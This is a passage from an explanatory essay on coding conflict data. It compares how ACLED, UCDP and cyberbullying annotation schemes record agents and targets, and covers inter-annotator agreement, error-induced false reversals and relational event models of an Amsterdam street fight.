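| ACLED | Battle: "Non-state actor overtakes territory" | Battle: "Government regains territory" |
| UCDP | Side A: government. Side B: SPLA | Side A: government. Side B: SPLA |
| PLOVER | Source: SPLA. Target: Sudanese military | Source: Sudanese military. Target: SPLA |

ACLED does better here than in the militia example. Its actor columns don't show the reversal, but its subtypes of battle show who gained the town each time. However, if a change of control lasts a day or less, ACLED codes it as an "Armed clash", which doesn't show who acted against whom.

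The UCDP rows would have different dates and deaths but the same roles for the two sides. PLOVER's rows show the reversal if the software also finds a report of the first capture.

### When a battle also kills civilians

Suppose four villagers also die during River's reprisal. If they were caught in the crossfire, ACLED adds them to the battle's death toll and mentions them in its notes. It does not list them as a party or mark the event as targeting civilians. UCDP also includes them in the battle's deaths, but counts civilian deaths in a separate column.

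If River's fighters attacked the villagers separately, ACLED records a second event, with River as the perpetrator and the villagers as the target. UCDP can likewise record a separate event of one-sided violence. Whether River appears as a perpetrator therefore depends on whether the coder thinks the killings were part of the battle, which a brief news report may not make clear. For imprecise shelling or bombing in a conflict with a government, UCDP by default counts the deaths as part of the fighting unless the reporting or context shows that the attackers deliberately targeted civilians.

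UCDP's category of one-sided violence covers only governments and groups that have announced a name. If River never announced one, UCDP could record its battles with another unnamed militia, but could not record a massacre of villagers by River as one-sided violence. ACLED includes unnamed attackers, listing them as an "Unidentified Armed Group" if necessary.

The two projects also define civilians differently. UCDP classifies people by membership, so an active member of a militia is not a civilian even when unarmed. ACLED classifies them by their situation during the act, which is closer to labelling roles act by act. A soldier killed at home while off duty, or a fighter executed in prison, can therefore count as a civilian.

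### Should a dataset leave out the aggressor?

ACLED's *Can it be assumed that Actor 1 is the aggressor?* (2023) explains that ACLED uses no specific criteria to decide which party to list as Actor 1, so the label does not identify the aggressor. ACLED may record in its notes who started an event if a source reported it, but it warns that this information may be biased.

ACLED doesn't divide deaths between the sides because most reports don't consistently include that detail, and its reliability varies when they do. The same argument applies to naming the aggressor. After a clash at night, each side may say that the other opened fire, and a coder who has only the two statements can't tell which is true. Choosing one would mean recording one side's claim as if it were fact.

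Some research doesn't require data on who acted against whom. *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict* (2022) groups ACLED's battles into chains mainly by their dates and locations.

When a dataset does not record direction, users may infer it from the order of the columns. Walther, Leuprecht and Skillicorn (2016), in *Wars Without Beginning or End*, studied 3,231 events involving 179 organisations in and around the Sahara. They read ACLED's columns as an attacker, a collaborator, a target and a group that may have assisted the target. They built a network of who attacked whom and identified groups that were "net attackers".

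In one example, a set of clashes in Mali on 12 January 2014, Walther and colleagues treat French and Malian troops as the attackers and two Islamist groups, Ansar Dine and MUJAO, as the targets. That may be correct, but the word "clashes" doesn't show who attacked. They used an early version of the data, and the warnings described here are more recent, so they may not have overlooked any. But if the order of the columns was arbitrary then too, a group may count as a "net attacker" partly because coders tended to list it first.

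By contrast, Bonato, Eikmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Centrality in dynamic competition networks*, treated ACLED's events as having no direction unless civilians were involved, because the data do not show who initiated them. This is the safer reading, but it changed what they could measure. Their method ranks a group by how many targets it shares with other groups. Without a direction, it counts shared opponents, some of which may have been the attackers.

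Zhukov, Davenport and Kostyuk (2019), in *Introducing xSub*, combine 21 collections of data on violence. They exclude ACLED and UCDP's event dataset from counts that require a known initiator and target, on the grounds that neither records who acted against whom. This is too strict, since both record it for attacks on civilians. Most of the other collections identify initiators and targets, so researchers can often record who acted against whom, even if some of those labels are wrong.

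Leaving out the aggressor is better than guessing, but it is better still for a dataset to allow "unknown" and "disputed" as agents and record who made each claim. For events with no known agent, listing the parties alphabetically would make readers less likely to mistake the order for a judgement.

### What the news leaves out

Even a scheme that records who acted against whom depends on somebody reporting each act. If no news outlet reports River's reprisal, the record contains two attacks by Hill and none by River, so Hill looks like the only aggressor. This could happen if reporters can reach Hill's victims but not River's.

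Högbladh describes media coverage as very uneven, varying with news agencies' budgets, priorities and office locations. UCDP tries to compensate by adding local media, reports by human rights groups and other sources where international coverage is thin. *Mapping the long-term trajectories of political violence in Africa* (2026) cites earlier research that found ACLED less prone to reporting bias than the Social Conflict Analysis Database. That finding only compares the two datasets, so it doesn't show that ACLED's coverage is complete.

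Reports that summarize several days of fighting can also hide reversals in who attacked whom. One of UCDP's examples is a Ukrainian government statement that 29 people had died in six days of clashes with separatists. If other reports don't allow coders to separate the clashes, UCDP enters them as one event. ACLED divides such totals between days, so twelve deaths over three days of fighting become three events with four deaths each, even if all twelve people died in a single ambush.

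UCDP has a column for the original source of the information, such as the police, eyewitnesses or a rebel spokesman. An analyst who has added labels for who acted against whom can use the column to check whether a group appears as the attacker mainly in its enemies' accounts.

Another option is to code detailed histories written after the event. *Introducing ICBe* (2024) does this for international crises over about a hundred years, treating each crisis as a series of moves. Its case studies include the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the crisis in Crimea and Donbas in 2014. Histories can include moves that daily news missed, but few local feuds like the one between Hill and River will ever have a detailed history written about them.

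## Labelling roles post by post in online harassment

Online harassment should be easier to label act by act than armed conflict, because each post is a separate act with a fixed place in a written record. Much of the research on roles uses a scheme from AMiCA, a project at the universities of Ghent and Antwerp. *Guidelines for the Fine-Grained Analysis of Cyberbullying* (Van Hee, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2015) sets out the scheme's rules.

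### A score for the post and a role for its author

Annotators read the posts in order, within the original conversation where it is available. They give each post a harmfulness score of 0 (no sign of bullying), 1 (some signs) or 2 (serious signs, such as a grave threat or telling someone to commit suicide). If a post scores 1 or 2, they also give its author one of four roles. The table includes the number of English posts with each role, from *Enhancing the Identification of Cyberbullying through Participant Roles* (Ratnayaka, Atapattu and colleagues, 2020).

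| Role | What the author does | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Harasser | Starts the harassment | 3,576 |
| Victim | Suffers the harassment | 1,356 |
| Bystander-defender | Helps the victim and discourages the harasser | 424 |
| Bystander-assistant | Joins in or encourages the harasser without having started it | 24 |

The name "harmfulness score" is misleading. The post "Why are you guys so mean? What did I do wrong?" gets a 1 because it is a sign of bullying. An analyst who counted every post scored 1 or 2 as a harmful act would count victims' pleas as attacks.

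Annotators then mark the words that fit categories such as threat, insult, defence and encouragement for the harasser. The same words can belong to two categories.

*Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text* (Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) describes a corpus of 113,698 English and 78,387 Dutch posts from 2013. They come from ASKfm, a site where users ask each other questions, anonymously if they wish. Trained linguists found signs of bullying in about 5 percent of the English posts and 7 percent of the Dutch ones. Their agreement (kappa) on this was 0.59 for English and 0.69 for Dutch, but those figures don't cover the role of a post's author. The nearest evidence on roles is agreement about the marked words, which was 0.45 (English) and 0.63 (Dutch) for defence but only 0.21 for encouraging the harasser in Dutch. It can be unclear, for example, whether a bare "LOL"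 under an insult is encouragement.

The scheme has no role for people who see the bullying and ignore it, because they are hard to recognise in text. They are probably the largest group. *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data in which 75 percent of people had been bystanders to online bullying, compared with 11.2 percent who had been bullies and 8.2 percent who had been victims. Leaving out silent readers is reasonable in a record of acts, but it means the record can't show how many people saw a victim humiliated.

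In *Identifying Cyberbullying Roles in Social Media*, Sandoval, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) use a fifth label, "bystander-other", for every comment with a score of 0. Most of these comments are ordinary chat, so the label does not identify passive bystanders either. In one example, a user assures another that they are not ugly and threatens to stab whoever said so. The reply is a declaration of love with a row of kisses. Its author is labelled "bystander-other", but is probably the person who had been called ugly.

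### When the victim answers with an insult

The AMiCA guidelines include a post whose author tells a group of people that they are vastly uglier than the author. Annotators mark the words as both self-defence and an insult, but they label the author "victim" because "harasser" means the person who started the harassment. AMiCA therefore labels the author's role in each post but defines that role by the whole event.

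An invented exchange between A, B and C shows the effect:

| Post | Agent and target | AMiCA role of the author |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A calls B ugly | A to B | Harasser |
| 2. B calls A uglier | B to A | Victim |
| 3. C calls A an idiot and tells A to stop | C to A | Bystander-defender |
| 4. A tells B to die | A to B | Harasser |

The direction between A and B reverses twice, but A is always labelled the harasser and B the victim. The advantage is that nobody reading the labels would think B's retort made B the bully. But the roles alone don't show whether B retorted or only asked A to stop.

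The label also depends on what the annotator can see. Under the guidelines, annotators choose "harasser" when they can't tell whether an offensive post comes from a harasser or from a victim defending themselves. If post 1 were missing, they would probably label B the harasser in post 2. The rule makes annotators more consistent, but when it produces a wrong label, it is always a victim fighting back who is labelled a harasser.

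An analyst can recover some reversals by searching for insults in posts by victims. Following a pair is harder, because the scheme has no field for the target, and two anonymous questions may or may not come from the same person. Sandoval and colleagues propose letting a comment have several roles, such as defender and harasser. That would suit C, whose post 3 both defends B and insults A, but the record would still need a target for each role.

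### Labels for people and for whole threads

Research on school bullying uses the term "bully-victim" for a pupil who bullies others and is also bullied, usually according to questionnaires about a period of weeks or months. Like the double label that US police use for bar brawls, the term omits the order of events. It also doesn't show who the other parties were. A boy who is bullied by older pupils and bullies younger ones is a bully-victim, even if he never bullies anyone who bullies him. B, who insulted A once in reply, probably isn't one.

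Post-level and person-level labels are therefore useful for different questions, and researchers may want both. Sandoval and colleagues cite research in which people who encouraged online bullies also scored highest for bullying others. A researcher has to follow people across incidents to find that an assistant in one is a harasser in the next.

In *Role Identification based Method for Cyberbullying Analysis in Social Edge Computing*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used software to sort 3,231 users of the Chinese platform Weibo into nine roles according to their behaviour, emotions and profiles. These roles can show what kinds of people join a pile-on, but not who was answering whom in a particular post.

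Other datasets label whole incidents or comment threads. *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (2025) treats spotting bullying language and predicting whole incidents as separate tasks. A label for an incident or thread can reflect everything in it, including repetition, but it doesn't show who attacked whom. Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues (2025), in *CyberAgressionAdo-Large*, also point out that the branches of a thread on sites such as Reddit often involve different users and are unrelated to each other, so one label for the thread could cover several separate quarrels.

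### Classifiers from 2020 and 2024

The AMiCA team built its own role classifiers, which reached an average F1 of 0.56 for English and 0.57 for Dutch (Jacobs, Van Hee and Hoste, 2020, *Automatic classification of participant roles in cyberbullying*). F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

Ratnayaka and colleagues divided the task into two steps. A first model sorts posts into bullying (by harassers and assistants) and defending (by victims and defenders). A second model then separates harassers from assistants, and a third separates victims from defenders. All three use BERT, a language model from 2018, and classify each post without the rest of the conversation.

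The first step caused most of the problems. On its own, the third model scored 0.95 for victims and 0.85 for defenders, but the first scored only 0.67 for recognising defending posts. When the steps were combined, the score for victims fell to 0.60. The most common error was labelling a victim as a harasser, typically when the victim swore back. For example, one victim told a harasser "you're living proof that abortion should be legal", and the wording alone doesn't show who started the exchange.

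The models received only posts that annotators had already linked to bullying. Together they labelled about 76 percent of these posts correctly. Labelling every author a harasser would have been correct for 66 percent.

Sandoval and colleagues gave their models slightly more context. ASKfm posts come in pairs of a question and an answer, and the models received both when labelling either one. This means they labelled each question using the answer that came after it, but they never received the rest of the conversation. The best model was a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which the researchers trained with extra artificial examples of the rarer roles.

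| Role | F1, Ratnayaka and colleagues | F1, Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harasser | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Victim | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Bystander-defender | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Bystander-assistant | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bystander-other | not included | 0.91 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 model could also assign a fifth role. Neither model could recognise assistants, who account for only 24 posts and sound much like harassers.

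The 2024 model labelled 23 percent of victims' comments as harassers' and 8 percent of harassers' comments as victims'. Harassers wrote more of the comments, so this came to roughly 300 mistakes in each direction. Some would be hard for anyone to avoid. In one pair, the question is "come visit me" and the answer is "busy". The annotators labelled the person asking a harasser and the person answering a victim, presumably because of something elsewhere in the conversation, but the model labelled the person answering a harasser.

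The overall F1 of 0.835 overstates the model's performance because it is weighted by the number of comments, and almost half of the test sample was "bystander-other". A plain average over the five roles is 0.61. In the full corpus, about 96 percent of comments are "bystander-other". If the model made errors at the same rate there, it would give a bullying role to about 10,000 harmless comments, nearly twice the number that really have one. Sandoval and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.893 with a confidence threshold, but they used the correct labels to decide when to switch to the model's second choice, so nobody could achieve that score on new posts.

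### New data in 2025 and 2026

These classifiers are built on models far smaller than today's, but better models don't remove the shortage of suitable data. The survey *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) still reports that few public datasets have role labels, examples are spread very unevenly across roles, the boundaries between roles are unclear, and roles may shift during an incident. It also describes a move towards models that use the conversation and the pattern of replies.

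Role-play is one way to get whole conversations. Ollagnier and colleagues collected 36 French group chats, with 5,789 messages, from school pupils randomly assigned to play bullies, supporters of either side or a conciliator (a mutual friend who tries to settle the dispute). Researchers played the victims, to spare pupils the experience. The annotation scheme builds on Ollagnier's *CyberAgressionAdo-v2* (2024), which labels what each message does in the conversation, including its author's intention and the context it responds to. This is closer to act-by-act labelling than AMiCA's four roles are, because an insult that answers an attack can be labelled differently from one that starts the attack.

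But a participant who has been told to play a bully can't show how often real bullies become victims, because the role is assigned for the whole case before anyone has typed anything.

People don't always behave as their assigned role suggests, though. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, used a language model to classify the messages in ten role-played WhatsApp chats. Commands and accusations made up 20 percent of the messages by the victims' supporters, compared with 9 percent of the bullies' and 5 percent of the victims'. This is one reason why it is hard to separate attack from defence using software.

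Kazemi and colleagues compared the role-plays with chats written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2, all since superseded. Apologies and defensive language made up 25 percent of the messages by victims' supporters in the role-plays, but between 71 and 99 percent in the models' chats. Because supporters in the artificial chats mostly defend, a classifier trained on those chats could do badly on supporters who attack.

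### Repetition and unequal power

In the standard definition of bullying, from the psychologist Dan Olweus, the bully intends harm, causes it repeatedly and has more power than the victim. A single post can contain evidence of intent, but it usually can't show that the behaviour is repeated or that the target is unable to fight back.

Van Hee and colleagues (2015) therefore dropped repetition and unequal power as criteria, and defined cyberbullying as online text that is aggressive or hurtful towards a victim. They also dropped repetition because one post can humiliate someone repeatedly if many people read or share it, and unequal power because power online may depend on anonymity or technical skill, which annotators can't see.

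The drawback is that "harasser" can mean anyone from a person who has hounded someone for months to a person who was rude once. Under Olweus's definition, the exchange between A and B might not be bullying. B's quick retort suggests that B can hit back, and if the two are equals, the exchange is a quarrel. AMiCA's annotators would still have to name a harasser and a victim.

Seeing more of the conversation helps people, but they may still lack evidence of who has more power. Kazemi and colleagues asked three experts whether 20-message excerpts contained repeated, intentional aggression with a power imbalance. By majority vote, the experts judged that all the excerpts from the role-plays did. However, the excerpts came with labels for the bully, the victim and their supporters, so the experts already knew who was supposed to have more power.

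Projects can use both definitions. Annotators can label each post with its author, its target and whether it is an attack, and leave "bullying" for a second stage that considers the relationship between the two people. Researchers can then measure repetition by counting one person's attacks on the other over a chosen period. Someone still has to judge the balance of power, using evidence such as how many people joined each side and whether the target ever answered. That judgement also matters for a verdict on the whole case. This approach requires accounts that researchers can follow over time, which anonymous questions on ASKfm don't provide.

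## Checking whether annotators agree

The agreement scores quoted so far range from 0.21, for spotting encouragement of a harasser in Dutch posts, to 0.90, for the roles of fighting monkeys. Researchers get these scores by having at least two people label the same material independently and comparing the labels. If the labels differ a lot, either some of the annotators are wrong or the codebook doesn't suit the material.

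### Kappa and alpha

Suppose two annotators label the direction of the same 100 harmful acts between A and B:

| | Second annotator: A to B | Second annotator: B to A |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A to B | 40 | 10 |
| First annotator: B to A | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 acts, but some of that could be luck. Each annotator uses each label half the time. Two people guessing at those rates would both choose "A to B" for a quarter of the acts and "B to A" for another quarter, so they would agree on 50 percent. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

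κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The observed disagreement Dₒ is 0.2 here and the expected disagreement Dₑ is 0.5025, so alpha is 0.602. Kappa's chance level depends on how often each annotator uses each label, while alpha's comes from all the labels pooled. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows that alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Alpha can count small disagreements less than large ones, which suits a severity scale. In one of the paper's worked examples, four observers give 12 items values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if all mismatches count equally and 0.82 if the values are treated as ranks.

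Researchers disagree about how high a score should be. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) reports that most people who annotate language regard 0.8 as good and 0.67 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Many medical researchers accept anything above 0.4. The Amsterdam kappas for levels of aggression and the overall alpha of the news corpus are above 0.4 but below 0.8.

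When a label is rare, both measures can be low even if the annotators agree on most acts. Suppose 95 percent of acts are conflict behaviour and 5 percent are interventions. Two annotators who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so 90 percent agreement is slightly worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio show that with a label this rare, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. This is useful because an annotator who labelled everything as conflict would be right 95 percent of the time without recognising a single intervention.

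### Finding the same act

The two annotators in the example received a ready-made list of acts. With raw video, each annotator has to find the acts first, and two people will almost never mark exactly the same start and end. One may record a scuffle as three acts and the other as one.

In *Growing Communicators* (2026), a video study of toddlers' interactions, both coders found 77 percent of the events. They agreed on 84 to 93 percent of the labels, and kappa was lowest (0.67) for who had initiated the interaction. If those percentages cover only the events that both coders found, the coders named the same initiator for between 65 and 72 percent of all events.

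A project therefore needs a rule for deciding when two records refer to the same act. Under the Amsterdam rule (same behaviour, agent and target within one second), two records that put B's shove in the invented fight at 0:10 and 0:12 would not match. A five-second window would match them but could also create false matches. For example, if the rule required only the same agent and target, one coder's record of B's punch at 0:25 would match the other's record of B's kick at 0:28 if each coder had missed the other act.

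Mudford, Martin and colleagues compared such rules by having 12 observers record behaviour from video and checking the results against a reference record. Exact matching seemed too strict when the behaviour occurred 23.5 times a minute, while allowing a time window seemed to inflate accuracy. Acts occurred at about the same rate in the street fight that Lakdawala and colleagues modelled.

Under the Amsterdam rule, if two coders see the same punch but disagree about who threw it, their records don't match, so the disagreement looks like two missed acts. Matching acts by time and behaviour first, and then comparing the agents, is a better way to find out how often coders get the direction wrong.

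For text, Mahmoud and colleagues matched two marked passages if they shared at least half their length. The overlap between "Putin" and "President Putin" is all of the shorter passage but only a third of the longer one, so a codebook should specify which length counts. The matching rule can change the result a great deal. *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023) compares the parties that annotators chose for roles such as hero in news articles. The names matched exactly 41 percent of the time, but a measure of similar meaning gave an average of 0.91. The paper still describes agreement as low, which is reasonable because such measures tend to be high even for unrelated phrases.

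Comparing the two records second by second also avoids matching. *Observer Agreement for Timed-Event Sequential Data* (Bakeman, Quera and Gnisci, 2009) compares time-based methods like this with event-based ones, which match whole events. The time-based approach gives long acts more weight. If C holds A for seven seconds, the hold counts seven times as much as a one-second punch, although the punch matters more for finding reversals.

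Other measures score boundaries and labels together. Krippendorff's unitizing alpha compares the stretches that different annotators marked by looking at where they overlap. Gamma, introduced in 2015, first pairs one annotator's acts with the other's, leaving some unpaired if necessary. Gamma is the better choice for short blows, because a small difference in timing can leave no overlap. If one annotator marks a one-second punch as starting at 0:14 and another at 0:15, unitizing alpha treats the two stretches as a disagreement, while gamma can still pair them.

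However, a single agreement score won't show what went wrong. *STEADY* (Esselink, Oomen and Roelofsen, 2025) presents a free tool that reports separately how well annotators agree on finding events and on labelling them. The tool also shows which annotators and labels have the most unmatched events, and can include the annotators' confidence.

Agreement on labels that link two acts needs to be checked separately. *Evaluation of inter- and intra-rater reliability of video analysis* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.51 for spotting contact between racers in ski and snowboard cross and 0.45 for spotting a loss of balance. For a loss of balance linked to contact, kappa was only 0.10, though this figure is uncertain because there were just 18 such events. The result is relevant here because "defence" and "retaliation" require the same kind of link to an earlier act.

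### How small errors create false reversals

Even annotators who usually get the direction right can produce a misleading number of reversals. Suppose an annotator gets the direction of each act wrong with probability e. A transition between two successive harmful acts in a pair is misread if exactly one of the two directions is wrong. If both are wrong, the errors cancel out. The probability of misreading a transition is therefore:

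q = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

With e = 0.1, q is 0.18. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transitions are real reversals. The annotator recognises 82 of them and misses 18, but misreads 162 of the other 900 as reversals. The record then contains 244 reversals, so a true rate of 10 percent appears as 24.4 percent.

| Directions wrong | Transitions misread | Reversal rate in the record (true rate 10%) | Recorded reversals that are false |
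|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 11.6% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 17.6% | 49% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 24.4% | 66% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 35.6% | 81% |

Researchers can estimate q without knowing which labels are wrong. Two equally accurate annotators disagree about an act when exactly one of them is wrong, which also happens with probability 2e(1 − e). So if they disagree about the direction of 18 percent of acts, q is about 0.18. When the two directions are equally common, kappa is then 0.64. Even at a kappa of 0.8, q is 0.1, and half of the recorded reversals would be false if the true reversal rate were 10 percent. A kappa high enough for counting acts may therefore be too low for counting reversals.

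An analyst who knows q can correct the recorded rate:

true rate = (recorded rate − q) / (1 − 2q)

In the example, the corrected reversal rate is (0.244 − 0.18) / 0.64 = 0.1. The correction works for the overall rate but doesn't identify which reversals are false. If more than half of the transitions are real reversals, as in the invented fight, errors make the observed rate too low rather than too high.

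The calculation assumes that annotators find every act, put the acts in the right order and choose between only two directions for each. It also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for every act. Real errors often come in runs. An annotator who confuses two men in similar jackets may reverse ten acts in a row, but this misreads at most two transitions, one at each end of the run. Missing a single act, however, can hide two reversals. If A hits B, B hits back and A hits B again, an annotator who misses B's blow misses both reversals. And if two annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their disagreement rate will underestimate q.

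### Knowing the ending and taking sides

Annotators can make the same mistake because they know how the fight ended or sympathise with the same side. Linda Carli tested how endings affect judgement in *Cognitive Reconstruction, Hindsight, and Reactions to Victims and Perpetrators* (1999). Participants read a story about a man and a woman that ended either in rape or in a marriage proposal. Each group found its own ending more predictable and misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it.

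In the classic experiment on sympathy, *They Saw a Game* (1954), Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students at Dartmouth and Princeton the same film of a rough football game between the two universities and asked them to note every infraction. On average, the Dartmouth students saw just over four by each team. The Princeton students also saw about four by their own team, but nearly ten by Dartmouth.

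Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues found something similar in *They Saw a Protest* (2012). Everyone watched the same demonstration, but half believed the protesters opposed abortion and half believed they opposed the US military's ban on openly gay soldiers. Viewers' values affected whether they thought the protesters had obstructed or threatened people. Other researchers have repeatedly found that people judge a man's aggression toward a woman more harshly than a woman's toward a man.

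None of these participants were trained annotators with a codebook. Carli's readers relied on memory, while an annotator can look at an act again. "Infraction" and "threat" also require more judgement than "A punched B". The experiments therefore suggest a greater risk for labels of blame and motive than for labels of direction, except where the footage is unclear.

A project can test this on its own material. In the invented fight, half the annotators could label B's shove from a clip that stops at 0:12, and the other half could label it after watching the whole fight, including B's kick. If the second group calls the shove unprovoked more often, the kick has influenced the label. The same design can test the effect of sympathy if the two groups are given different information about who the fighters are.

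It also helps to choose annotators with different sympathies. Artstein and Poesio compare this to asking an optimist and a pessimist about a share. The two will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, but when they do, their advice is more trustworthy. If a friend of A and a friend of B both say that A threw the punch, A very probably did.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

If two annotators disagree about who threw a punch, at least one of them is usually wrong, and they can often find out by replaying the video. A third person can then settle on one label. But if they disagree about whether B's shove wronged A, they may agree on what happened and differ only on whether an insult can justify force. Replaying the video won't resolve that disagreement, and recording a single final label would hide it.

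When annotators disagree because of their own politics, a codebook can sometimes remove the disagreement by asking only how the article portrays someone. In *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions*, annotators had to label Donald Trump a hero if the article presented him as someone who could mitigate climate change, whatever they thought themselves. Agreement was still low, which shows that an article's portrayal isn't always obvious.

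Projects should generally settle disagreements about direction and visible harm, but keep the original labels so they can still measure agreement. For blame and inferred motive, it is better to keep every annotator's label. If six of ten annotators blame B for the shove, the record should show six and four, because a single label of "B" would look the same as a unanimous answer. The record should also show who gave each label, because a split between two groups of annotators means something different from scattered guesses. Artstein, in a chapter on annotation, recommends using disagreement to explore patterns in the material.

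Systematic disagreements between annotators also affect models trained on the labels. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations in which models learned these disagreements, while random noise did little damage. If one annotator always excuses the smaller fighter, a model could learn to do the same.

### Signs that a codebook is failing

Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff recommends testing a codebook with at least three annotators who work independently from instructions fixed in advance. The sample should contain enough examples of each label to produce at least five agreements by chance. If a label applies to 5 percent of acts, two annotators would both assign it by chance to only 0.25 percent of acts, so the sample would need 2,000 acts. Most projects will have to add examples of rare labels to the test.

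These signs suggest that the codebook needs more work:

- Annotators agree on the labels of shared acts, but each finds many acts that the other doesn't. The definition of an act, or of where one ends and the next begins, is probably too vague.
- Overall agreement is high, but annotators rarely agree on interventions or defence.
- The people who wrote the codebook agree with each other, while newcomers using the same text don't. The authors may be relying on rules they never wrote down.
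- Agreement is good only after annotators have discussed the cases.
- The team is still adding rules during the main coding. Mahmoud and colleagues revised their guidelines in early weekly meetings, which is sensible at that stage, but any labels that predate a new rule need another check.
- In disputed acts, one annotator nearly always names the same party as the agent.
- Labels for early acts change when annotators can't see the ending.
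- Annotators never use "unknown", even for blurred footage or a report that two groups "clashed".

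## Measuring how often roles reverse, and what whole-case labels lose

Once annotators have listed the acts in a fight and agreed on who did each one, an analyst can use three measures to calculate how much a single label per person leaves out. Each measure uses the harmful acts between two people, in time order. For A and B in the invented fight, those acts are an insult (A to B), a shove (B to A), a punch (A to B), another punch (B to A) and a kick (B to A).

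### Three measures for a pair

The reversal rate is the share of transitions between successive acts in which the direction changes. In the invented fight, three of the four transitions are reversals, so the rate is 75 percent.

The entropy of direction shows how evenly the two people share the harmful acts. If a share p of the acts goes from A to B, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

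H is 0 bits when one person commits every act and 1 bit when each commits half. In the invented fight, p is 0.4 and H is 0.97 bits, so the acts are split nearly evenly.

The label error is the share of acts that the best single perpetrator label gets wrong. In the invented fight, the best label is B, which is wrong for two of the five acts, or 40 percent.

Only the reversal rate depends on the order of the acts, as four conflicts of ten acts each show:

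| Harmful acts between X and Y | Reversal rate | Entropy (bits) | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X commits all ten | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| X commits nine, and Y hits back once in the middle | 22% | 0.47 | 10% |
| X commits the first five, and Y the last five | 11% | 1 | 50% |
| X and Y take turns | 100% | 1 | 50% |

In the third conflict the direction changes only once, but a single label is still wrong for half the acts. A conflict with frequent reversals will always have a poor whole-case label, because each wrongly labelled act can produce at most two reversals, one just before it and one just after. The number of wrongly labelled acts is therefore at least half the number of reversals.

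All three measures depend on what counts as a harmful act:

| Acts counted in the invented fight | Reversal rate | Entropy (bits) | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0.97 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Physical acts only | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0.81 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Punches and kicks only | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0.92 | 1 of 3 (33%) |

An analyst can also weight the acts by severity. A's two acts account for 4 of the 13 severity points, so naming B as the perpetrator is wrong for 31 percent of the harm. If C's punch counts too, naming B as the only perpetrator is wrong for three of the six harmful acts in the fight.

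A high reversal rate in one short fight is weak evidence that people were hitting back. Two acts by A and three by B can occur in ten different orders, and half of those contain at least three reversals. Annotation errors can also add false reversals. To find out whether being hit makes people more likely to hit, researchers need more acts and a statistical model.

### Relational event models

A relational event model estimates how past acts change the chance of each possible next act. Three people can act toward each other in six directions (A to B, B to A, A to C and so on), and ten people in 90. At each moment t, the model gives every direction from a person i to a person j a rate:

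λᵢⱼ(t) = exp(β · xᵢⱼ(t))

Here x is a list of numbers calculated from past acts, such as how often i has acted toward j. β is a list of weights, one for each number, which the software estimates from the data. A positive weight means a higher number makes an act from i to j more likely. The probability that the next act goes from i to j is the rate λᵢⱼ divided by the sum of the rates for all directions.

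Suppose A has just punched B, and x contains only one number, which is 1 if i was the target of the last act and 0 otherwise. Let its weight be 1.2. B's two possible acts then each have a rate of exp(1.2), or about 3.3, while the other four each have a rate of exp(0), or 1. B has a 62 percent chance of acting next, compared with 33 percent if the weight were zero. But B is as likely to act toward C as to hit A back (31 percent each), so this model can be used to show that targets become agents, but not that they retaliate.

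### One street fight in Amsterdam

Lakdawala and colleagues fitted a fuller model to the Amsterdam fight with 220 acts in nine minutes. Ten people took part, including three employees of the establishment outside which they fought. The table shows the main weights for the start of an act.

| What might make an act from i to j more likely | Weight | p |
|---|---|---|
| i has often acted toward j (repetition) | 2.43 | < 0.001 |
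| j has often acted toward i (reciprocity) | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| i was recently a target | 1.20 | 0.003 |
| i recently acted | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| j was recently a target | 2.18 | < 0.001 |
| j recently acted | 3.09 | < 0.001 |
| j has often been a target | 3.71 | < 0.001 |

The recency measures equal 1 immediately after an act and fall to 0.1 after nine seconds. With a weight of 1.20, someone who has just been a target acts at about 3.3 times the rate of someone who hasn't been one for a long time, other things being equal. After nine seconds, the difference is about 13 percent. The weights for repetition and reciprocity apply to a running total of past acts, which is on a different scale, so the repetition weight of 2.43 doesn't mean that repetition matters twice as much as recency.

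Supporters of act-by-act labels can point to the weight of 1.20. If targets tend to act within seconds, labelling someone a victim for nine minutes will miss much of what that person does. The weight of 3.09 fits this too, since people who had just acted were likely to become targets.

Supporters of whole-case labels can point to the strong repetition in this fight. Acts tended to go from the same people to the same targets, and people who had often been targets tended to remain targets. Being targeted often by one person did not clearly make someone more likely to act toward that person. A fixed label for each pair would therefore have described much of the fight correctly.

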